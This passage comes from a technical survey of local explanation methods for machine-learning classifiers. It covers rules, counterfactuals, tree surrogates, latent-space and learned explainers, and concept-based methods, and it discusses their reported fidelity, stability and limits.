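|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest after prison | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Peer-to-peer loans | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

Across all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, precision was 93% to 100% for anchors and 66% to 81% for LIME applied everywhere. The tuned LIME user had higher coverage in five combinations, and anchors did in four. The advantage of anchors is that people know when to apply them, which also made them faster to use in a study with real people.

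The weakness of anchors is that they can have low coverage. An anchor for the rearrest network applied to about one test record in ninety. Rules get especially narrow near the decision boundary. The classifier gave one person in the census data a 0.57 probability of a high income, and the anchor needed nine of twelve possible conditions, including country, race, age band and occupation. Almost any change to this record would have changed the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that such a rule gives little insight except that the boundary is close, and that a LIME list may be preferable there. They also note that two anchors for different classes can apply to the same input, but consider this unlikely.

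A broad rule can be very informative. For a system that answers questions about pictures, the anchor for "What animal is featured in this picture?" was the single word "What". The system answered "dog" to almost any question that began with "What", including one about the floor.

In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) treat anchors as approximations of sufficient reasons, which are sets of feature values that guarantee the class. If a solver can represent the whole classifier, it can find a sufficient reason by starting with every feature of x and trying to drop them one at a time. A feature can be dropped if the solver proves that no input with the remaining values gets another class. This takes one check per feature and leaves a set from which nothing more can be dropped. However, the solver needs access to the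 classifier's internals. The set can also be longer than an anchor because it has to guarantee the class even for absurd inputs.

### LORE: a rule and its alternatives from one tree

An anchor for a refused loan shows what was enough for the refusal but not what would reverse it. LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations) shows both. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) fit a small decision tree around x and read both the rule and its alternatives from it.

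They make the neighbours with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over several generations. It runs twice, once to find neighbours with the same class as x and once to find neighbours with the other class. For the second run, the score of a candidate z is

fitness(z) = [f(z) ≠ f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [z = x]

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. A candidate at distance 0.1 scores 1.9 if its class differs from that of x and 0.9 if it doesn't, while x itself scores 0. The other run gives the higher score to candidates in the same class as x.

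Each run begins with identical copies of x. In every generation, the algorithm selects the fittest candidates, swaps some feature values between pairs of them, and replaces others with values drawn from the data. After ten generations, LORE merges the two populations into about 1,000 neighbours, half of each class. The surrogate tree therefore always has examples of both classes. But half the neighbours have the other class even where that class is rare near x, so the tree's fidelity is measured on an artificial mixture.

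Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the next step with a 22-year-old clerk who has an income of 800 and whose loan the classifier refuses. This applicant's path through the fitted tree gives the rule that a clerk aged 25 or under with an income of 900 or less is refused. For each path that ends in approval, LORE then counts the conditions the applicant fails.

| Path to approval | Conditions the applicant fails |
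|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income over 900 | 1 |
| Age 18 to 25, other job | 1 |
| Age over 25, other job, income at most 1,500 | 2 |
| Age over 25, income over 1,500 | 2 |

LORE keeps the paths with the fewest conditions to change, so it gives the applicant two equally ranked answers, earning more than 900 or having a different kind of job. The count ignores how hard each condition is to meet, so needing an income above 900 and needing one above 9,000 would each count as one change.

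In tests on census, criminal-justice and credit data, LORE's tree agreed with the classifier on x itself 96% of the time. When Guidotti and colleagues changed records according to the counterfactual rules, the classifier agreed with the tree's prediction for the changed record only 59% of the time on average. Four simpler ways of making neighbours did worse, at 35% to 50%. LORE moves a value just past the tree's threshold, so a small error in the threshold is enough to leave the record on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. An applicant who followed the advice could easily be refused again, so anyone using LORE should check each suggested change with the classifier first.

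The rule can also change from run to run. The algorithm that builds a decision tree chooses one question at a time and never revises it, so when two questions are almost equally good for the top of the tree, a few different neighbours can change everything below. Guidotti and colleagues generated ten rules for each input and measured how much the rules overlapped, dividing the number of features two rules shared by the number that appeared in either. For a neural network on the credit data, the average overlap was 0.69 for LORE and 0.53 for Anchors. For a support vector machine, another type of classifier, it was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors. The measure is lenient, because "income at most 900" and "income at most 1,500" count as the same feature.

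### The smallest change that flips the class

A counterfactual is the input closest to x that the classifier puts in another class. Deleting either "not" or "bad" from "not bad film" gives a counterfactual, because the classifier then labels the review negative. The Shapley values of the two words did not show whether deleting "not" would have this effect.

Vidal and Ferry write the definition as a search over feasible inputs:

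x* = argmin d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where f returns a class. The result is a point on or just beyond the decision boundary. If it really is the closest one, then every feasible input nearer to x than x* has the same class as x. The distance therefore gives a range within which the decision is safe, which a weighted list doesn't.

The closest contrasting case depends on how the analyst measures distance. Suppose our loan applicant's probability of default falls by 0.004 for every extra 1,000 of income and rises by 0.01 for every extra 1,000 requested. The applicant earns 31,000, asks for 15,000 and has a probability of 0.62, which has to fall to 0.5. With the earlier standard deviations of 20,000 for income and 5,000 for the request, four reasonable distance measures give four different answers.

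| What the search minimises | Income needed | Request needed |
|---|---|---|
| Total change, in standard deviations | 61,000 | 15,000 |
| Straight-line distance, in standard deviations | 52,600 | 11,600 |
| Largest single change, in standard deviations | 49,500 | 10,400 |
| Total change, in money | 31,000 | 3,000 |

All four are correct and lie on the same straight boundary. An applicant who receives only one of them would not know that the others exist, or that requesting 1,000 less has the same effect as earning 2,500 more. The two slopes would have shown this trade-off directly. The applicant would also have to work out whether making only part of the change would help, and whether the boundary stays straight between the four points.

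Vidal and Ferry list further properties a useful counterfactual should have. It should change only what the person can change, change few features, resemble real data, and still work after small disturbances or a model update. Since several counterfactuals can meet these requirements, users may also want a varied set.

Many search methods follow the classifier's gradient from x until the class changes. These methods scale well, but Vidal and Ferry warn that they can get stuck, miss a feasible counterfactual, or change x far more than needed. If a search overshoots, its result doesn't give a safe range, because closer inputs with the other class may exist. Exact solvers avoid these problems for some classifiers. For a random forest, a solver can represent the path of x′ through every tree, add rules such as "age cannot fall", and prove that no closer solution exists. As with sufficient reasons,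 the solver needs access to the model itself.

### Trees as summaries

The summary can also be a whole tree instead of a single path through it. For "not bad film", a tree that tests for "not" and then for "bad" has four leaves, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. It matches the classifier exactly, while every weighted list is off by at least 0.225 on some combination of words. A tree that tests only for "not" is no better than a list containing only "not", since both have an R² of 0.35.

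In *LIMEtree* (2020), Sokol and Flach use one regression tree to explain several classes at once. LIME fits a separate list for each class, and the lists can appear to contradict each other. Each leaf of the tree holds the probabilities of all the chosen classes, so a reader can see on which inputs the probability of "husky" rises as that of "wolf" falls. Sokol and Flach derive six kinds of explanation from a single tree, including rules and contrasting cases. They measure the tree's complexity by its depth or its number of leaves, and a tree of depth d can have up to 2^d leaves. With ten image segments, a tree with 1,024 leaves can give every combination of segments its own leaf and match the classifier on all of them, but it would be too large to read.

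In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) try to improve the fit by softening the tree's thresholds. In an ordinary tree, incomes of 34,999 and 35,001 can lead to different leaves. A neural decision tree replaces the sharp split with tanh(γu), where u is the distance past the threshold and γ sets the sharpness. This value runs from −1 for one branch to 1 for the other. With γ at 1, as in their experiments, an input 0.1 units past the threshold gets a value of 0.10 and is divided almost evenly between the branches.

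Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's method, NDT-LIME, fits an ordinary tree to the altered copies, then converts it into a small neural network with one unit for each split and one for each leaf. It trains all the thresholds and leaf values together to lower LIME's weighted squared error. They used it to explain a network with four hidden layers on eight datasets. Fidelity in the table is R² on altered copies. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the feature weights from repeated runs, where 1 means the same proportions every time.

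| Dataset | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, ordinary tree | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.816 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.931 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.973 |
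| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.990 |

The neural tree fitted best on seven datasets. The linear surrogate was clearly better on Ames Housing, and it also did better than an ordinary tree on Diabetes. Trees approximate a steady slope with a series of steps, which may be why they fit less well where the model is close to linear.

Stability was at least 0.96 for the other two surrogates on every dataset, but fell to 0.816 for the neural tree on Digits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this variation is a by-product of a more expressive surrogate and can help uncover a more faithful explanation. This is little help to someone who runs the method once, because they see only one of the possible explanations.

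Softening also makes the tree harder to read, because each prediction blends several leaves and a single path from root to leaf only approximates what the surrogate computes. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos maintain that a person can still trace such a path. Their stability scores compare lists of feature weights, not paths or rules. The fidelity of 0.960 on California Housing was measured on the whole soft tree, and a rule or list extracted from it may fit the model much less well.

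They also prove that the gradient of a neural tree changes smoothly as the input moves. The proof covers a single fitted tree, but LIME fits a new one for every input. When they compared explanations of neighbouring records, the neural tree's explanations were more alike than the ordinary tree's on five datasets and less alike on three.

### Putting questions to a tree

A counterfactual that requires an applicant to become younger is useless, and a fixed summary gives the applicant no way to request another. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that lets the user add requirements and request a new counterfactual. The tool works on a decision tree, which can be the classifier itself or a global or local surrogate for a more complex one.

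ReasonX expresses each path of the tree and the user's requirements, such as "age cannot fall", as linear inequalities. A solver then finds the inputs that satisfy both the path and the requirements. In a small example from State and colleagues, the class is 0 if x₁ + x₂ is below 5 and 1 otherwise. If both features start at 2 and x₁ is fixed, x₂ must be at least 3 to change the class. This region contains every allowed contrasting case, and (2, 3) is the closest.

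The user can also leave part of the input open. In another example, a cup of water is liquid when the room temperature and the heater's contribution add up to between 0 and 100 degrees. If the user specifies only a room at −10 degrees, ReasonX returns the heater settings that keep the water liquid, from 10 to 110 degrees. Sometimes it returns "No answer", which means that no input meeting the requirements reaches the other class, so a refused applicant would learn that no change within those requirements leads to approval.

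ReasonX finds the closest counterfactual in each leaf with the other class, reports the distances, and lets the user choose. In one demonstration, the distances were 0.18 and 0.89, and the user could take the nearer counterfactual or decide that the farther one was more practical.

With a surrogate, all these answers describe the tree rather than the original classifier, the same problem that made LORE's advice fail so often. ReasonX can check for this by drawing 10,000 points from the region it proposes and reporting the share that the original classifier also puts in the new class. The check treats all points in the region as equally likely, so it can include unrealistic ones, and it works only if the region fixes every categorical feature and limits every numerical one. The answers also depend on how the analyst generated the neighbours. State and colleagues varied only the numerical features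 when they built local trees, so those trees can't support any conclusion about changing jobs.

Retraining can make a counterfactual obsolete. State and colleagues trained one tree on each half of the census data and treated them as an old and a new version of the same model. For one person, the old tree predicted a high income if capital gains exceeded 5,095.5, while the new tree's threshold was 5,119. Someone who had aimed for 5,100 based on the old tree would have just missed the new threshold.

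### What each form keeps and what it costs

The forms differ in how much of the classifier's local behaviour a reader can recover from them.

| Form | Interactions | Direction and size of effects | Where it applies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted list | Lost | Both kept, as averages | Usually unstated | One number per feature |
| Rule | Kept for the conditions in the rule | Lost | Wherever the conditions hold, with few exceptions | One condition per feature needed |
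| Tree | Kept | Both kept, if leaves hold probabilities | The neighbourhood used for fitting | Doubles with each level |
| Counterfactual | Only the joint effect of one change | Direction of one change that works | Safe range around x, if the search is exact | One value per changed feature |

Conditions are shortest when a few features act together, as in "not bad film". They work poorly when many features each contribute a little. Suppose a classifier returns the positive class if at least six out of ten yes-or-no features are present, and that x has all ten. If each feature is present in half the copies, any five features form an anchor with a precision of 0.97, so there are 252 such anchors. Someone who receives only one of these rules would conclude that five of the features matter and the other five don't. Removing any five features flips the class, so there are also 252 equally small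 counterfactuals. A tree would need hundreds of leaves to match the classifier exactly. A weighted list gives all ten features the same weight, which is much closer to how the classifier works than any single rule is.

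## Learned summary features

An analyst can let a program learn parts of the summary from data instead of designing segments and value ranges by hand. The program can learn how to measure closeness between inputs, which features to write the summary in, or the explainer itself, which is the procedure that turns an input into a summary. These choices are separate, and only learning the features changes the summary's vocabulary. If the program learns the measure of closeness, our loan applicant still reads about income and years of service, but the analyst fits the surrogate to different neighbours. If it learns the explainer, the applicant gets the same kind of list faster.

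### Closeness in a latent space

Straight-line distance between pixel values is a poor guide to whether two images are alike. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* that moving an object slightly or changing the lighting alters many pixel values, although a person sees almost no difference. A common remedy is to use an autoencoder, a neural network made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the input from that code. A short code can keep only what varies most across the data. The analyst then measures distances between codes instead of between inputs.

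*ALIME* (Shankaranarayana and Runje, 2019) changes only how LIME chooses and weights artificial records. It draws a large set of records once and encodes them all with an autoencoder. For each explained input, it keeps the records with the nearest codes and weights them by latent distance. The surrogate is still a weighted sum of the original columns. On three medical datasets, its prediction at the explained input was closer to the classifier's than LIME's was, and its weights varied less over ten runs. But the datasets were small. The hepatitis data cover 155 patients, so a 70% training share gave the autoencoder fewer than 110 examples to learn what makes two patients alike. *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME* (Ranjbar and Safabakhsh, 2022) later replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree and reported better fidelity and stability than ALIME.

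In *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) moved all of LORE, which extracts a rule and its alternatives from one decision tree, into a latent space. Their method, ABELE, encodes a handwritten digit as four numbers. A genetic algorithm generates similar codes, and a network trained to recognise implausible codes filters those out. The decoder turns the remaining codes into images, the classifier labels the images, and ABELE fits a decision tree to the codes and labels.

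A rule from this tree might require the third number to be above 0.7, which a reader can't interpret. ABELE therefore uses its rules only to generate images. Exemplars are new images that satisfy the rule for the explained image, and counter-exemplars satisfy a rule for another class. In one case, the exemplars showed that a nine is still classified as a nine as long as its upper loop is closed, and a counter-exemplar with a gap in the loop was classified as a four. ABELE also produces a heat map from the typical pixel differences between the image and its exemplars, which shows which areas can change without changing the class.

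Pictures avoid the problem of naming features, but the reader has to work out which differences between two pictures matter. Guidotti and colleagues tested the pictures on a simple program, not on people. The program gives a new image the label of the most similar example it has. With up to four examples, ABELE's pictures were more useful to the program than real images picked by two older methods, but the advantage disappeared with more than four. The latent tree agreed with random forests more closely than LIME's surrogate did, but slightly less closely with neural networks. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023) applies ABELE to photographs of skin lesions.

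### A summary in the user's own attributes

Vlassopoulos and colleagues wanted users to choose which attributes a summary uses. An auditor could ask for a summary in terms of "smiling" or "blurry" if someone has labelled a set of images with those attributes. Like Laugel and colleagues, they also wanted the summary to describe the decision boundary instead of the probabilities around the input.

Their method, DBA-Att (decision boundary approximation with attributes), works on classifiers with two classes. To prepare for each dataset, the analyst first trains a variational autoencoder. Its codes roughly follow a standard bell curve in every dimension, which makes straight-line distance between codes a reasonable measure to use. The analyst then fits a logistic regression for each attribute that predicts from an image's code whether the attribute is present. Its coefficients form a direction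 in the latent space, θ_j, along which attribute j becomes more probable.

To explain one image with code z₀, DBA-Att takes three steps:

1. **Find the boundary.** It takes the training images of the other class whose codes are nearest to z₀, and searches the straight line from z₀ to each. It decodes the midpoint of the line, asks the classifier for its class, keeps the half in which the class changes, and repeats. Ten halvings narrow the crossing point to about a thousandth of the line. The crossing point closest to z₀ becomes the boundary point z_b.
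2. **Sample there.** For every attribute, it marks the two points z_b + αθ_j and z_b − αθ_j, where α is proportional to the distance between z₀ and z_b. It draws random mixtures of all these points, decodes them and has the classifier label them.
3. **Fit the summary.** It replaces each sampled code with its predicted attribute probabilities, puts these on a common scale, and fits a logistic regression to the classifier's labels. The coefficients are the summary.

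The bisection search takes little compute because it moves only along lines, so the compute it needs hardly depends on the number of dimensions. Sampling evenly from a ball around z_b would require a number of copies that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so DBA-Att samples only along the attribute directions.

### The artificial Iris test

There is usually no way to know which attributes really determine a network's decision, so Vlassopoulos and colleagues built a dataset in which they did know. A program draws flowers from five numbers: petal length (PL), petal width (PW), sepal length (SL), sepal width (SW) and colour (C). A flower belongs to class A if it meets both of these conditions, and to class B otherwise:

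0.33 PL + 0.33 PW + 0.33 C < 0.5

0.33 PL + 0.33 PW + 0.33 SL > 0.4

Each condition defines a flat boundary, or hyperplane. Sepal width is irrelevant. Larger petals can bring a flower into class A by reaching the lower limit or take it out by exceeding the upper one. These opposite effects tend to cancel out in a surrogate that averages over both boundaries, even though petal size matters at each.

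A neural network trained on 4,000 of these pictures classified 98.75% of the test pictures correctly, so its boundary must have been close to the two hyperplanes. The explanation methods that used attributes received only yes-or-no labels, such as whether the petals were longer than the midpoint of their range. The experiment compared DBA-Att with three other methods. LIME-Att used the same autoencoder and attributes but LIME's sampling and weighting. CEM-MAF, a contrastive method, looks for a similar image in the other class. The third, a global method, fitted one linear model to all the training data, using the five true numbers.

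The table gives averages over 50 test images. The similarities are cosine similarities between a summary's weights and a hyperplane's coefficients.

| Method | Similarity to the closest hyperplane | Similarity to the better-matching hyperplane | Latent distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBA-Att | 0.858 | 0.925 | 0.6 |
| LIME-Att | 0.570 | 0.719 | 1.0 |
| CEM-MAF | 0.458 | 0.640 | 1.0 |
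| Global | 0.403 | 0.454 | 1.8 |

A similarity of 0.925 corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees between the weights and the true coefficients, and 0.719 to about 44 degrees. The last column shows how far one must move from the image in the summary's recommended direction before the class changes.

Learned features explain little of DBA-Att's advantage over LIME. In a simplified test, Vlassopoulos and colleagues dropped the pictures and gave the methods the five numbers directly. The tabular version of their method scored 0.998 against the better-matching hyperplane, and LIME scored 0.773. This gap of 0.225 was slightly larger than the 0.206 gap in the full test, so most of the advantage probably comes from sampling at the boundary. DBA-Att scored 0.925 in the full test, which suggests that going through a real network, an autoencoder and attribute predictors lowers its score by about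 0.07.

The full test also favoured DBA-Att in several ways. DBA-Att's developers designed the benchmark, which has flat boundaries that suit a linear summary and five numerical attributes that vary independently. DBA-Att tries many sample spreads and keeps the one whose summary reaches the boundary soonest, which is also what the last column measures, while LIME-Att kept its default kernel width. LIME also doesn't aim to describe the boundary, and this difference can reverse a conclusion. For one patient in a heart-disease dataset, the tabular version of DBA gave the number of major vessels a large positive weight and LIME gave it a large negative one.

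Both hyperplane scores are imperfect. For some flowers in class B, crossing the closest hyperplane doesn't change the class, so a correct summary can score badly against it. The score for the better match avoids this, but the hyperplane that counts as the right answer then depends on the summary being scored.

The fidelity figures for DBA-Att and LIME-Att don't show which method is better, because they measure different things on different samples. DBA-Att's surrogate correctly predicted 97.0% of the classifier's labels, while LIME-Att's had an R² of 0.217, which is the share of variation it explained. Vlassopoulos and colleagues say that no single measure of fidelity fits all the methods. DBA-Att's samples also differ from the boundary point only along the attribute directions, so its fidelity can stay high even if the user has forgotten an attribute that matters.

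A more serious limit is that the experiment left out the 10% of flower test images whose predicted class changed when the autoencoder rebuilt them. (The figure would have been 26% without an adjustment that kept the version of the autoencoder that best preserved the classifier's probabilities.) The classifier was relying on something in these images that the autoencoder lost or distorted, so the method can't explain some of the cases in which an explanation might be most surprising.

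### Smiling women in celebrity photographs

Vlassopoulos and colleagues then used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. They trained a network to separate smiling women from everyone else, and it classified 91.5% of test photographs correctly. The summaries used nine attributes, with predictors trained on 9,000 labelled photographs.

Across 30 photographs, both DBA-Att and LIME-Att gave large weights to "male" and "smile", as they should. Both also found that the network responded to open mouths and to blur, which are not part of the class's definition. A heat map of important pixels couldn't have shown the effect of blur, because blur is a property of the whole picture. CEM-MAF got the direction of the "male" attribute wrong. DBA-Att's advantage over LIME-Att almost disappeared here, with average distances to the boundary of 2.0 and 2.1.

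Nobody knows the correct explanation of this network's behaviour, and the two unexpected findings have other possible explanations. People often open their mouths when they smile, so a predictor trained to recognise open mouths may partly recognise smiles. Autoencoders of this kind also tend to produce slightly blurred pictures, and the network was given only reconstructed pictures during sampling. DBA-Att and LIME-Att share the same autoencoder and predictors, so their agreement doesn't rule out either explanation. Blurring real photographs and checking whether the network's output changes would test the effect of blur directly.

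### Learned explainers

LIME starts from nothing for every input and may need thousands of queries each time. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, proposed training one network on many inputs so that it can explain a new one in a single pass. Their method, L2X, has a selector that picks k features of the input x, and a predictor that sees only those features, x_S, and tries to reproduce the classifier's output Y. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

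E[ log q(Y | x_S) ]

where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the classifier's output. The selected words or pixels are the summary. The summary features are the same as in LIME, and only the way of choosing them is learned.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) found a serious flaw in this scheme. When L2X could select only one pixel of a handwritten digit, its predictor still identified the digit correctly 96% of the time. No single pixel contains that much information. The selector had classified the digit itself and used the pixel's position as a code. If it selects one position for every seven and another for every three, the predictor only has to learn which position stands for which digit. The summary then has high measured fidelity, but a person learns nothing from it.

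They also proved that a selector can leave out a feature that decides which other features matter. In one of the artificial datasets in *Learning to Explain*, one feature determines which of two groups of features sets the class. The selector can mark only the group in use, and that choice reveals the value of the deciding feature without including it. In a hospital, the missing feature could be a blood test for heart damage that determines whether doctors should look at a heart scan or a chest X-ray.

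The remedy is to train the predictor on randomly chosen features, so that it never has a chance to learn the selector's code. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, also rely on random subsets. They train a network to output Shapley values φ(x) by minimising the error that KernelSHAP minimises, averaged over many inputs instead of one at a time:

E[ ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φ_i(x) )² ], summing over the features i in S

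Here v(S) is the output with only the features in S present, and the random sets S are drawn from the Shapley kernel. Training does not require the true Shapley values as targets. A large enough network outputs those values if it minimises this error exactly while its outputs are constrained to sum to v for the full input minus v(∅).

On tables with up to 96 columns, sampling methods needed at least 200 queries per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy. For photographs, the summary features were the squares of a fixed 14 × 14 grid. On a collection with ten classes, training took 146 minutes, after which FastSHAP explained 1,000 photographs in about 2.4 seconds. KernelSHAP took 1,090 minutes for the same photographs, so FastSHAP would be faster after about 135 photographs, even counting training. Grad-CAM took 18 seconds and needed no training, so FastSHAP would save time over it only after more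 than half a million photographs.

By default, FastSHAP estimates the observational version of Shapley values, which can give credit to features the classifier doesn't use. A learned explainer can also be wrong on unusual inputs without any sign of the error, because it doesn't query the classifier around the input it is explaining. Comparing its explanations with those of a slower method on a sample of inputs would give some idea of how often this happens.

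### Concepts inside the classifier

The attributes in DBA-Att are directions in the latent space of a separate autoencoder, which the classifier never uses. Other methods look for concepts in the classifier's own activations, the numbers its inner layers compute for an input. These methods need access to the inside of the network, but the concepts they find are available to the classifier, which may not use all of them.

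Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. To get a vector for "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and fits a linear model that separates the classifier's activations on them from its activations on other pictures. The vector points from the other pictures' activations towards those of the striped ones. The weight of "striped" for an input is the rate at which a class score rises as the input's activations move along the vector. As with user-defined attributes, the analyst has to think of the concept beforehand.

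Sparse autoencoders find candidate concepts without being told what to look for. An ordinary autoencoder makes its code shorter than the input, while a sparse one makes it much longer and keeps most of it at zero. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives the usual form:

z = ReLU( W_e (h − b) )

Here h is the list of activations, W_e and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second learned matrix reconstructs h from z. Training favours accurate reconstruction and few nonzero entries in z, in the hope that each entry will respond to one concept.

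These features are easy to put in a weighted list if h comes from the layer just before the output. The class score is then a weighted sum of the entries of h. Since h is approximately a weighted sum of the entries of z, the score is too. For example, if the entry for sarcasm is 2.0 for a film review and each unit lowers the score for "positive" by 0.6, sarcasm contributes −1.2. The part of h that the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct also contributes to the score, and the summary should report that contribution as unexplained.

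Recent work applies sparse autoencoders to both text and image classifiers. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) extracts concepts from language models that classify text. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a visual tool for exploring how sparse autoencoder features relate to a classifier's predictions and errors. The paper contrasts SAEfarer with HypotheSAEs, which uses the same kind of features to form hypotheses about a labelled dataset and so describes the data rather than the classifier. For images, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's own training data and combines it with one- to three-word concept phrases from language models.

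The entries of z have no names. Researchers usually name an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most, but *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* warns that this may fail when a feature isn't tied to one place in the image. If the ten images that activate a feature most all show dogs on grass, the feature could stand for dogs, grass, or a kind of outdoor light.

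In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) offer a way to check such guesses, though they apply it to ordinary units of a network. They fit a linear map from a classifier's last hidden layer to the latent space of an image generator, using 5,000 generated images per class. They can then raise the activation of a single unit and generate the corresponding picture. Comparing the pictures from before and after the change shows what the unit encodes, and software measures how the size, brightness, texture and shape of parts such as eyes and ears differ. The pictures can show only what the linear map carries over and the generator can draw.

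Self-explaining networks, which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed in 2018, build the concepts into the classifier. For each input, such a network computes a weight for each concept, multiplies the concept's value by that weight, and adds the results to get its output. The list of weights is therefore part of the calculation rather than an approximation of it. The concepts still need names, and Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) note in *Explanations Go Linear* that these networks are not designed to explain an existing classifier.

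### One encoding for a whole dataset

Piaggesi and colleagues borrow the idea of weights that depend on the input for their own method, ILLUME, which explains existing classifiers of tabular data. ILLUME trains a neural network once on the whole dataset. For each record x, the network outputs a matrix W(x), which turns the record into a short code z by simple weighted sums of its columns. A single global surrogate, such as a logistic regression with coefficients β, then predicts the classifier's output from the codes. Because each code is a weighted sum of the columns, the surrogate's coefficients translate back into weights for the original columns:

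ψ_j = Σ β_r W_jr(x), summing over the entries r of the code

Our loan applicant's income is 1.05 standard deviations below the average, and their request and years of service are each one above it. Suppose the network gives this applicant the codes z₁ = −0.5 × income + 0.4 × request and z₂ = 0.87 × years, and the global surrogate is z₁ − 0.5 z₂. The weights are then −0.5 for income, 0.4 for the request and −0.435 for years of service. They give a score of 0.49, which a logistic regression converts to a default probability of 0.62. Another applicant would get a different matrix and so different weights, but the same surrogate.

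Almost any function can be written as a weighted sum if the weights may change freely with the input, and the applicant then can't use the weights to work out what a small rise in income would do. ILLUME's training therefore penalises matrices that change quickly between neighbouring records. It also rewards codes that are close together when the records are similar and when the classifier's outputs are similar.

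Piaggesi and colleagues compared the weights with known right answers from artificial classifiers, again by cosine similarity.

| Columns (irrelevant ones) | ILLUME | LIME | SHAP | Accuracy of ILLUME's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (0) | 0.588 | 0.420 | 0.303 | 87.6% |
| 8 (0) | 0.476 | 0.267 | 0.350 | 79.9% |
| 16 (0) | 0.181 | 0.102 | 0.030 | 78.6% |
| 32 (16) | 0.133 | 0.076 | 0.031 | 77.5% |
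| 64 (48) | 0.077 | 0.054 | 0.030 | 73.3% |

ILLUME came first in every row of this table. With 64 columns, however, all the methods were close to useless, and one logistic regression on the original columns scored 0.080. In a separate test that used rules instead of weights, an ordinary decision tree on the original columns did best overall. Piaggesi and colleagues expected this because the artificial classifiers in that test were built from such trees.

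The last column matters because when ILLUME's surrogate disagrees with the classifier, ILLUME returns the explanation for the nearest record that has the same predicted class and on which the two agree. With 64 columns, the surrogate disagreed with the classifier about a quarter of the time, which means many people would receive an explanation computed for someone else. Piaggesi and colleagues call this "perfect fidelity", but it guarantees only that the surrogate agreed with the classifier on the other record.

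On 18 real datasets, ILLUME's weights did not differ significantly from those of the best method in robustness (LIME) or faithfulness (SHAP). Faithfulness here meant giving similar explanations to records with similar predictions, which ILLUME's training directly encourages. ILLUME has a clearer advantage in speed. With 16 columns, it took 8.5 seconds to train and then a few thousandths of a second per explanation, while LIME needed about eight seconds per explanation with only eight columns.

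ILLUME learns an encoding, but the reader never sees it. The summary is written in terms of the original columns, so the method relies on people already understanding them.

### Hand-designed or learned features

The main argument for learned features is that they can represent properties, such as tone, that image segments can't. With a few thousand photographs labelled by tone, an auditor could measure the weight of "sepia" in the "retro" classifier. Concepts from a sparse autoencoder are more useful for finding out what to ask, because the auditor doesn't need to suspect beforehand that tone matters. Learned spaces also fit the data better, since a face altered using a good decoder still looks like a face, unlike one with black patches.

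The main argument for hand-designed features is that their meaning is clear. "Bad" in a summary of a film review means the word "bad", and anyone can delete it and query the classifier again. A learned attribute, however, means whatever its predictor picked up from the labelled examples. Vlassopoulos and colleagues give the example of a labelled set in which all the men have short hair and all the women long hair. The attribute "male" then stands for hair length as well as gender. If the classifier responds only to hair, the summary may still give "male" a large weight, and an auditor would conclude that the classifier discriminates by gender.

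To solve this, the auditor needs photographs of long-haired men and short-haired women, because more labels of the same kind would contain the same overlap. Vlassopoulos and colleagues also recommend moving an image along each attribute's direction and looking at the decoded result. If the hair gets shorter as "male" increases, the attribute is entangled. This check only detects entanglement that the decoder can render and a person can see.

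| Summary features | Source of their meaning | What they require | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, segments, value ranges | The analyst's definition | Very little | They can't express what the classifier responds to |
| Attributes learned from labels | The labelled examples | Labels for each attribute and a good autoencoder | An attribute absorbs whatever accompanies it in the examples |
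| Concepts found in the network | A name given afterwards | Access to activations | The name is wrong, or no name fits |

Labels can be expensive to collect. The nine attribute predictors for CelebA used 81,000 yes-or-no labels on 9,000 photographs. Those labels already existed, but a hospital that wanted attributes of skin lesions would need dermatologists to supply them.

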